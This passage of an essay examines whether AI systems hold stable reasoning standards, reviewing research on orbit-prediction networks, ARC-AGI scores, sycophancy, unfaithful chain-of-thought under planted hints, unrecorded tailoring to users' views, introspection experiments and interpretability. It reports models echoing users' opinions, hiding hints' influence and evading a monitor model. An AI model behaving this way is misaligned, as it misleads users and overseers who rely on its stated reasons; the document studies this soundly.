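The underlying mismatch remains, even though GPT-4 is long out of date and people have since had more than two years to learn where models fail. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that language models do well by human standards on familiar tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but their performance falls quickly on unfamiliar ones.

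### The orbit experiment

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton's law of gravity later explained the ellipses and applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

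They then trained it a little further on examples of the force acting on a planet, to see how it would extend them to new cases. Newton's law makes the force depend on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

A program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on neither the distance nor the second mass. The same method recovered Newton's law for all five samples when Vafa and colleagues applied it to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the method did not cause the failure.

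As with plus and quus, the network's nearly perfect record did not determine how it would handle new cases. Networks trained on the board game Othello behaved similarly in the experiment. When such a network had to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal next moves, which was all its training required.

In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, and had to fill in the missing values. Most of their answers were poor, although all three models can recite Newton's law. But the models were not told that the values were forces, and a person might not have realised this either.

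Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the original failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute a force. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many earlier positions the network received. With a hundred, its internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, the result was reversed.

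The same kind of data therefore led to Kepler's approach or Newton's, depending on a setting the engineers chose. Kepler's approach also gave better predictions, so a test of accuracy alone would have favoured the network further from Newton. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two, but nobody knows the equivalent setting for judging old letters.

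### ARC-AGI and unstated rules

ARC-AGI is a series of tests, devised by the researcher François Chollet, in which the solver has to work out an unstated rule. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, one "before" and one "after", and then has to produce the "after" grid for a new case. Like the series 2, 4, 8, the examples always fit many rules, but the answer key accepts only one result, the one people tend to find natural. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on private tasks from the first version, and each task in the second was solved by at least two untrained testers. A model that scores well must usually pick the same rule as people do, so ARC-AGI is better evidence of shared inductive habits than an ordinary examination.

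The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. People solved all 135 games, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, while every leading model scored under 1%. The scoring is strict. For each level, it compares the model with the second-best of ten first-time human players:

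score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that needs twice as many actions as that player gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

Scores rose quickly after that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* covers the large jump in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers the next one in September. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the two November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

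| Month in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A second setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the second setup and that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100%. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It therefore can't have wasted many actions testing rules that people would not have considered, unless people wasted even more actions themselves.

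Part of the rise may come from practice, because the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public by the time Anthropic developed Opus 5 and the company could have trained the model on similar games. Results that The Decoder reports from Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games support this suspicion. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

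A model and a player can also agree on a rule without having reached it in the same way. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, with entries such as "retract10 to2". This need not worry the historian, who does not mind how a colleague takes notes. But the games differ from her work in two respects. First, ARC Prize points out that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. A programmer wrote each rule down in full, whereas nobody has a rule for "too convenient". Second, a player who guesses wrongly finds out when the next move fails. A wrong verdict on a letter produces no such feedback, so a system with strange habits would not be corrected in this way.

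### Guessing what another person meant

A closer parallel to judging the letter is the board game Concept, in which players guess an idea from clues another player has chosen. No rule connects the clues to the answer, so the guesser has to see them as the other player did. In *Do You Get the Hint?* (2025), people found the answer about 92% of the time, while seven language models found it between 27% and 35% of the time. The models needed fewer guesses than people when both succeeded, but they often kept pursuing a wrong idea when the answer did not come easily, whereas people were better at rereading the clues.

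This difference matters more than a low score in general knowledge would, because knowing when to change one's mind is part of having standards of reasoning. However, the models included GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Given the rise in ARC-AGI scores, current models may not get stuck as often.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) gives some reason to think that more capable models will not automatically become more like people. It compares what people and models draw on to give abstract concepts their meaning. Models relied much more on associations between words. For example, a person might connect "suspicion" with a feeling or a remembered scene, while a model might connect it with "doubt" and "mistrust". Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones, and two experiments with different participants and materials gave much the same result.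 A model could still apply "suspicious" to the same letters as a historian does, but if its concept depends on different associations, the two are more likely to disagree about a letter unlike any that people have described in writing.

### Wording, opinion and pressure

If the system has a standard for judging letters, its verdict should not depend on how the historian phrases her question. Older models often failed simple versions of this test. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a 2024 study of eleven models in which reordering the options in a multiple-choice test could change the scores.

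In September 2026, the wording of a problem still affected how AI models answered it. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) gave models the same problem in formal terms and in scientific terms. In the formal version, Claude Opus 4.8 found the target answer in every case, Claude Sonnet 5 in 92% of cases, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 73%. Yet the scientific framing had a larger effect on the three Claude models in the study than on the three GPT models. A high score on one version of a problem therefore did not guarantee stable performance across versions.

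People's answers also change with wording. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the safer option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When the same option was described as letting 400 die, only 22% did. The models took different tests, so the rates are not comparable, but the experiment shows that an answer that changes with the wording is not in itself a sign of nonhuman reasoning. Asking a question in more than one way is a useful check on both people and models.

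A more serious problem for the historian is that the system may repeat her own opinion, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants for it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that a user who suggested a wrong answer could lower a model's accuracy by as much as 27%. They also found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

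The effect on the historian's calculation can be large. Suppose that, left to itself, the system calls 70% of false stories like the dealer's "too convenient" and 20% of true ones. This is the ratio of three and a half that took her from 70% to 40%. Now suppose that she says beforehand that she finds the story suspicious, and that in 40% of cases the system just agrees with whatever the user has said. It will then call a story too convenient with these probabilities:

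if the story is false: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82
if the story is true: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

The ratio falls to about 1.6, and she should lower her probability only from 70% to about 60%. If she had said that she believed the dealer, and the system still called his story too convenient, the ratio would be 3.5 as before, because a system that was merely agreeing with her would not have said so. She can estimate how often her system echoes its users by giving it the same letters in separate conversations, stating a favourable opinion in one and an unfavourable one in the other.

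A good reasoner should change her answer when someone gives her a reason to, but the ten models that Laban and colleagues tested in 2023 changed almost half their answers when challenged without one. People also yield to bare disagreement. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants heard several others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and went along with it about a third of the time. But Asch's participants faced a whole group rather than one doubtful user, so a fair comparison would require challenging people and models on the same questions in the same words.

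### A test built on Kripke's challenge

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue that better test questions alone will not establish that a model has learned a rule, because even a test quite unlike the training data adds only another finite list of cases. Kripke's appeal to a community does not help, in their view, because a model under test faces only a fixed record of the community's past judgements. They propose testing abstraction, which replaces particular values with variables, and recursion, which applies a procedure to its own output as often as necessary. These abilities would let a reasoner go beyond any finite list of cases.

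Their test of abstraction uses pairs of school problems. In one pair, Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to express her income as a formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, then use that formula to calculate the income of a laboratory that makes and sells ceramic parts. When two versions of the open model Qwen3 solved the new problems directly, the larger got 91.6% right and the smaller 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, the larger got 86.9% right and the smaller 72.0%, a gap of 14.9 percentage points compared with 1.4 when they solved the problems directly.

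Finding the right formula also did not guarantee applying it correctly. The larger Qwen3 model found the correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It applied 181 of these correctly to ordinary numbers, but only 90 to the most extreme ones.

To test recursion, Barman and colleagues gave the models an explicit rule for addition. The model adds the last digit of each number and any carried 1, writes down the result, removes those digits and starts again. The larger Qwen3 model got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. For the other 66, it evidently reached the answer some other way, or at least did not follow the rule as instructed.

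A person would also make slips in a 35-digit sum. If the model made independent slips at a constant rate per digit, its accuracy would fall from 90% at five digits to 0.9⁷, or about 48%, at 35 digits. Its actual accuracy was 39%, so much of the decline may be due to such slips. They cannot explain why Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero, because the same calculation predicts about 25%. Barman and colleagues did not give the sums to people, and their ten models were all well behind the best of 2026. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a leading model would do, but their method of checking the steps as well as the answer would work for any model that writes its steps down.

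Kripke's sceptic would not be satisfied even by a perfect result. He could reinterpret "abstraction" as he reinterpreted "count". But finite tests can still rule out a great deal. If the historian suspects that the system judges everything sensibly except relatives' copies, she can give it some relatives' copies. More generally, suppose the system departs from sound judgement in a proportion *d* of cases of a certain kind. The probability that *n* cases chosen at random will reveal no departure is:

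(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If *d* is 1% and *n* is 300, this is about 5%. So if the historian tried 300 family copies and found no departures, she could be fairly confident that departures were rarer than one in a hundred among copies of that sort.

She could not rule out a departure that happens once in ten thousand copies, or one that affects only a kind missing from her sample, such as copies that the daughter also translated. Some quus-like rules will remain possible however many copies she adds. With a colleague, she ignores nearly all of them because they are too strange for a person to follow. She is less justified in ignoring them with a network. The network in the orbit experiment predicted the planets' motion almost perfectly, but when given a few examples of force, it extrapolated from them using formulas that no physicist would have considered.

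## What AI systems say about their own reasoning

The historian would find out how a colleague judges family copies by asking why he doubts this one, not by giving him three hundred to judge. His reasons would give her some idea of what he would say about the next. When asked the same question, the AI system readily answers that the dealer profits from his story and that there is no other evidence of the fire.

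These reasons could help her even if they had nothing to do with the system's verdict, because she can check and weigh them herself. She might also learn from them how the system judges letters in general, for example that it would be less suspicious of an owner with nothing to gain. They would most obviously show this if they were faithful reports of what produced the verdict.

### Planted hints

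Nobody has a list of a model's real reasons to compare with its chain of thought, so researchers test whether the model reports a reason they supplied. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they infer that the hint caused the switch and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. In one of their tests, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the prompt contained example questions whose correct answer always came first. The models then favoured the first option on new questions but gave other reasons for their choices. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models that reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the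 time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a detailed explanation was not more likely to be faithful.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights and collected 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. The working acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint also made a large difference:

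| What the hint said about the wrong option | How often the working acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The models were therefore least open about the influences that matter most to the historian, a respected person's opinion and their own earlier answer.

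These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the written reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which began with a keyword search, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, the rate was 97.3% by this method and 53.9% by the main one. A model can mention the professor in its reasoning, write that it will consider the question independently, and then give its own reasons for the professor's answer.

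Some of the switches may also have been accidental, since Young asked each question only once without a hint. If 2% of answers moved to the hinted option for unrelated reasons, that would account for about 120 of the 650 switches towards a supposed earlier answer, and any working that credited the hint for those would be false.

Many users read only the final answer, which is even less informative than the workings. A keyword search found some acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt asked them to select exactly one option, so they had little reason to discuss where it came from.

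In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, reported on 15 newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They planted clues about the user's preferences instead of hints about the right answer. In one scenario, a county board had to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model could learn whether the user was liberal or conservative. Sometimes the clue was in the user's message, and sometimes a tool fetched it from a source such as her email. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer her views. Gema and colleagues then measured how often a model tailored its answer without recording the decision to do so:

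unrecorded tailoring = *f* × (1 − *r*)

Here *f* is the share of answers that follow the preference, and *r* is the share of those answers whose working includes a record of the decision to follow it. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those include a record, then 20% of all answers follow the preference with no record of the decision.

Depending on how the clue arrived, 43% to 58% of answers followed the preference. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when a tool supplied the clue than when the user did, and less often when they had to infer the preference. They tailored answers without recording it 3 to 21 percentage points more often when the clue came from a tool. Telling the models to credit every source narrowed this gap in seven of them and widened it in four. In the Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because they more often tailored answers to the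 user's own message without recording it.

So if the historian lets her system search her email and it finds a message in which she calls the dealer a crook, its verdict may reflect her opinion without any sign of it in the written reasoning. A second AI system might not catch the problem either. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rate how far each answer had been tailored. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would rate the tailored one higher about 72% of the time. Letting it read the reasoning too raised this by at most two percentage points. The 15 models all have downloadable weights, so the results do not directly cover the leading closed models.

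### People who explain choices they never made

People can also fail similar tests, which matters if the historian is considering asking a colleague instead. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published an experiment in which people chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the pair's position, which is an acknowledgement rate of zero by the measure that Chen and colleagues applied to models. People instead cited differences they thought they had noticed between the stockings.

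Petter Johansson and colleagues later asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave confident, detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Wu found it again in 50 people comparing answers from AI systems, who missed 91% of the swaps. One of them had chosen an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. When Wu's program showed her the other answer, which says Lucifer is a planet, she praised it as "specific and accurate".

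"Blindness" may be too strong a word, because many people notice the swaps. In a replication with faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people objected at once to 16.9% of the swaps, but by the end three quarters of the participants had reported some problem. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people detected 18.9% of swaps immediately and 60.9% at some point. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, which also measured participants' pupils, found that up to 80% of participants noticed swaps without reporting them. Some thought they had pressed the wrong button, and others took the swap for part of the experiment. However, a person who notices the swap and politely explains the swapped choice anyway is still not reporting why she made her original choice.

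Wu also calmly told 15 language models that they had preferred an answer they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The test was easier than the one given to people, because the models could still read their original choice and their reasons for it. When Wu had the models first give their choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still almost always objected.

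The experiments on people and models differ too much to compare exactly, but they give the historian no reason to assume that a colleague's explanation is faithful and the system's is not.

### Looking inward

People seem to know some things about their own minds that an observer could not work out. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether the same is true of models. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as whether it would continue a number sequence with an odd or an even number. They then trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same record of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions were still 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's.

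This success was narrow. Before the training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, and afterwards they still struggled to predict long outputs such as stories. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also objects that two models may differ in ways that make one better at predicting itself without any introspection.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the internal activity that a word such as "bread" produced in a model and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". To succeed, the model had to report the injection before writing the word and then identify the concept. The timing requirement ensured that the model could not infer the injection from its own text.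 At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 27B, whose weights anyone can download, and counted detections whether or not the model named the right concept:

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Detected an injection | False alarms |
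|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After training as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with its tendency to refuse requests removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The untrained version could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. Training it as an assistant gave it this ability, although the trained version's tendency to refuse seems to have suppressed correct detections.

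False alarms can return when the prompt changes. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B gave the right answer in 75.2% of trials, but in only 37.9% when the prompt included a document in favour of AI introspection. With that document, it reported an injection in 97% of the trials that had none. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that Qwen and Llama models also often detect an injection but name the wrong concept, and that they often guessed "apple".

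These mistakes suggest that the models may notice only that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding trials that left the model's activity alone and put a strange instruction in the prompt, saying the model was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B frequently reported these instructions as injected thoughts. Even when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activity. They conclude that detecting an injection does not show that a model can introspect, but they leave open whether models can.

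One of Lindsey's other experiments resembles the swapped photographs. He wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the internal pattern for that word beforehand, Claude accepted the word as intentional, even though it had not chosen it. This is some evidence that Claude can access its own internal states, because its answer depended on its earlier state as well as on the text.

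*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, concludes that such access is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. A model that detected every injected word might still be unable to report how much weight it gave to the dealer's profit, just as a model can add correctly but misdescribe how it adds.

### Hila on reflective justification

Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that this sort of limitation keeps language models from having knowledge in the fullest sense, which Hila calls reflective knowledge. A person who has it can give reasons for her belief and recognises that she reached it reliably. Someone who understands the proof that transfinite numbers exist has reflective knowledge of them, unlike someone who only accepts the result from a textbook. People have to take most things on trust, as commuters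 do when they cross a bridge, but an engineer somewhere has to understand why the bridge stands.

Hila argues that a language model cannot fill the engineer's role because it has no access to the reasons its statements are well founded and cannot evaluate evidence for itself. It can still pass on information reliably, but only because people have already justified that information. The danger is that people will accept correct answers without understanding them and gradually lose the ability to justify claims themselves.

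If access to reasons means knowing what caused one's belief, the planted hints are evidence that models lack it, but the stockings are equally good evidence that people lack it too. Hila's example of the proof suggests it could instead mean understanding what supports a claim. A mathematician may not know why a lemma occurred to her and still be able to justify her theorem. The experiments on hints and injected words provide little evidence about this ability. Models sometimes state a rule correctly and then misapply it, which is better evidence that they lack the ability, though how often this happens varies greatly between models and tests.

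The claim that models only pass on what people have already justified is too strong. Nobody had justified the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude produced a proof, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. Hila accepts that models may find new patterns but holds that people must then validate and explain them. In this case, Lean did most of the validating, and Alpöge published the proof before he had mastered all of its mathematics. Hila could reply that the theorem will not be reflective knowledge until somebody understands the proof. That may be true, but mathematicians already have excellent reason to believe the theorem.

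Hila's argument is more persuasive for the letter, because no earlier expert has judged the daughter's copy and no program can check a verdict on it. If the historian copies "too convenient" into her catalogue without weighing the reasons herself, perhaps nobody has weighed them in Hila's sense.

### Reasons as commitments

An explanation can be useful even when it is not an accurate report, because it can commit the speaker to a standard. The stockings experiment is therefore not a good argument for no longer asking people for explanations. Brandom's view that whoever makes a claim takes responsibility for defending it extends naturally to reasons. Suppose the historian's colleague rejects a letter because the dealer annoyed him, but sincerely says that the handwriting is wrong. His explanation is false, but the historian can still ask him why he accepted another letter in the same hand,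 and he will have to change one of his verdicts or withdraw the reason. If he cares about being consistent, she can use his stated reason to predict his later verdicts, even though it did not produce the first one.

Some evidence suggests that people keep to reasons they never had. Wu cites experiments in which a secret swap had lasting effects. People's later choices between faces followed the choice the experimenter had attributed to them, and people who had defended a reversed political opinion changed how they intended to vote. Keeping to such reasons makes people more predictable, but not more likely to be right.

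Models show something similar within a conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism...* (2025) describes a model that tended to stick to its earlier answer when it could see that answer, but not when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. This is consistency with an answer rather than with a standard, and pressure easily overcomes it. When Wu explicitly pressured models to abandon a preference they had just stated, the median model did so 91.4% of the time.

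In a new conversation, the historian's system may have no record of what it told her last week. In that case, the standards it stated predict its verdicts only if they describe tendencies it has anyway. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well models describe such tendencies. The study measured how models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 behaved in nine sets of tests, for instance how often they gave up a correct answer under pressure in each of many academic subjects, and asked the models to predict these rates. The correlation between the predicted and measured rates was 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

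Showing the models the exact test questions raised the score to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked them about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the answers predicted each model's behaviour at least as well, at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still, at 0.35. The answers seem to reflect a rough theory of how AI assistants behave and little knowledge of how they differ from one another. The models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. The leading models were no better than smaller ones at describing their own behaviour.

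A forecast of how often one will give in to pressure is not the same as a standard for judging evidence, and a model might keep to its standards better than it predicts its lapses. The historian can find out. Suppose the system says that the dealer's profit counts against his story. She writes twenty pairs of descriptions that are identical except that in one the owner is selling the letter and in the other he is giving it to an archive. She asks for a probability for each, in separate conversations. If profit made no difference, the seller's story would be as likely to get the higher figure in a pair as the lower one. The chance that it would get the lower figure in at least 17 of the 20 pairs would then be:

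(1140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.13%

A result like that would be good evidence that the system applies the standard it stated. Its verdicts could still depend on details it didn't mention, so she should also vary some of those, such as the dealer's surname or her own opinion of him.

If the system fails the test, she can point out the inconsistency, as she would to a colleague. A colleague might be embarrassed and take more care with the next letter, but with the system she may have to write the standard into each new conversation and keep checking that it has an effect.

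## What interpretability finds inside the networks

The historian can test her system's stated standards by changing details of the letter and comparing the verdicts. Researchers with access to a network can also examine the activity behind its answers. If they could see how the system weighs a dealer's profit against a burned original, she would learn something about how it might judge letters she has not tried. The researchers' methods work well on arithmetic but less well on beliefs, and are far from explaining a judgement like "too convenient".

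### Reading a network

Each layer of a language model turns every token in a sentence into a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If the points for true sentences lie further along some direction than the points for false ones, that direction may be how the network represents truth.

A probe, a small program that learns from labelled examples, is one way to find such a direction, but it can find only what someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of numbers as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large stock. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses one for Claude 3 Sonnet that had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed to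 have a meaning people could recognise, although Claude did the interpreting. One feature responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and sometimes to other bridges. When researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge.

The amplification matters because a feature might correlate with a topic without affecting the network's output. If changing the feature changes the output in the expected way, the network probably uses it.

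Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, graphed which features influenced which others on a given prompt, and tested the graph by intervening in the original model. Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", so Texas was an intermediate step and Claude had not simply memorised the sentence. The graph also included a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

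### Adding on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers from 0 to 112 as if on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 100 + 20 is 7, just as six hours after 8 is 2 on an ordinary clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

Nobody gave the network a method, but the researchers worked out from its weights which one it had learned. It turns each number into an angle, so that adding two numbers *a* and *b* becomes adding two rotations. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score based on:

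cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/113

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score. If *k* were 1, the answers next to it would score almost as high, about 0.998 compared with 1. The network uses five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

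The researchers confirmed this by removing frequencies from the network. Without the five, it performed no better than chance, but removing the other 95% slightly improved its performance.

At first, the network memorised its training sums. It had done this after about 1,400 passes through them, but it still failed on other sums and began to get those right only after about 9,400 passes. Between those points, tests would have shown little change, but the clock method was gradually forming inside the network. Nanda and colleagues could therefore see something about how the network would come to handle unfamiliar cases before this showed in its answers.

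Their explanation also gives more information about the network's rule than a list of correct sums could, because it shows why the answers are right, including for sums outside the training set. A quus-like exception would have to come from something in the weights besides the clock, and researchers could look for it. The explanation is not quite complete, since the cosines account for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores. It also covers only numbers up to 112. The network cannot take in a larger number, so nothing in the weights determines how it would add one.

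### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and found two paths running in parallel inside the model. One estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

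The planted hints showed that models leave influences out of their explanations. Here the researchers had independent evidence of Claude's method for adding and could compare it directly with Claude's explanation. They suggest that the two differ because Claude learned to explain sums from people's explanations, but learned to add through whatever adjustments to its weights improved its predictions.

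The difference affects which mistakes to expect. Claude could have wrongly answered 85 with either method, by forgetting to carry in the schoolbook method or by estimating below 90 in the two-path method. But 31 + 52 has no carry to forget, while a bad estimate could still turn 83 into 73 or 93. A user who believed Claude's explanation would have no reason to look for that mistake.

Using an unusual method does not mean following a different standard. A shopkeeper who works out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1 is adding just as much as someone who carries, because both are trying to get the sum right. Likewise, the historian has no reason to object if her system reaches sensible verdicts by steps she would not have used. She should object that its explanation does not help her predict where those steps go wrong.

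Claude used the same last-digit feature in text that does not look like arithmetic. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, so the volume's year was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active just before Claude predicted the year. When the team replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. The same part of the network also adds ordinary numbers and counts days of the week. It places each number on several circles. For example, 17 is at position 1 on a circle of two positions, 2 on a circle of five and 7 on a circle of ten. To show that these circles affect the answer, the researchers had to amplify them to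 many times their natural strength. They call their account compelling but incomplete.

Reuse of this kind is evidence about unfamiliar cases. The discovery that Claude uses the same feature for sums and for publication dates gives people reason to trust the addition involved in working out those dates. Without that discovery, even a thousand correct sums would give them little reason to trust Claude with the dates.

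### Propositional interpretability

The historian cares more about what her system believes about the letter than about how it adds. Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts would not tell her this. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system may be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition would not be enough either, because the system may believe it, want it to be true or only suppose it for the sake of argument. Propositional interpretability, as Chalmers calls it, aims to find out which propositions a system represents and what attitude it takes to each, including how strongly it believes them.

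The ideal would be a "thought log", a running record of these attitudes. For the letter, part of it might read:

The goal is to judge whether the daughter made this copy. I put the probability that she did at 0.4, and the probability that the dealer profits if people believe the story at 0.95.

A fuller log would also record which entries supported which others, so the historian could see whether the dealer's profit had affected the 40% figure. Nobody can produce such a log yet, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

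Each current method can supply only part of a log. Researchers can locate where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and change it to Rome, after which the model advises visitors to fly to Rome. But the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit has not changed a belief in the ordinary sense. A probe tests only propositions that someone chose beforehand. Sparse autoencoders can turn up unexpected concepts but do not show how the concepts combine into propositions. A chain of thought consists of sentences, but it often misrepresents the model's reasoning and leaves parts of it out.

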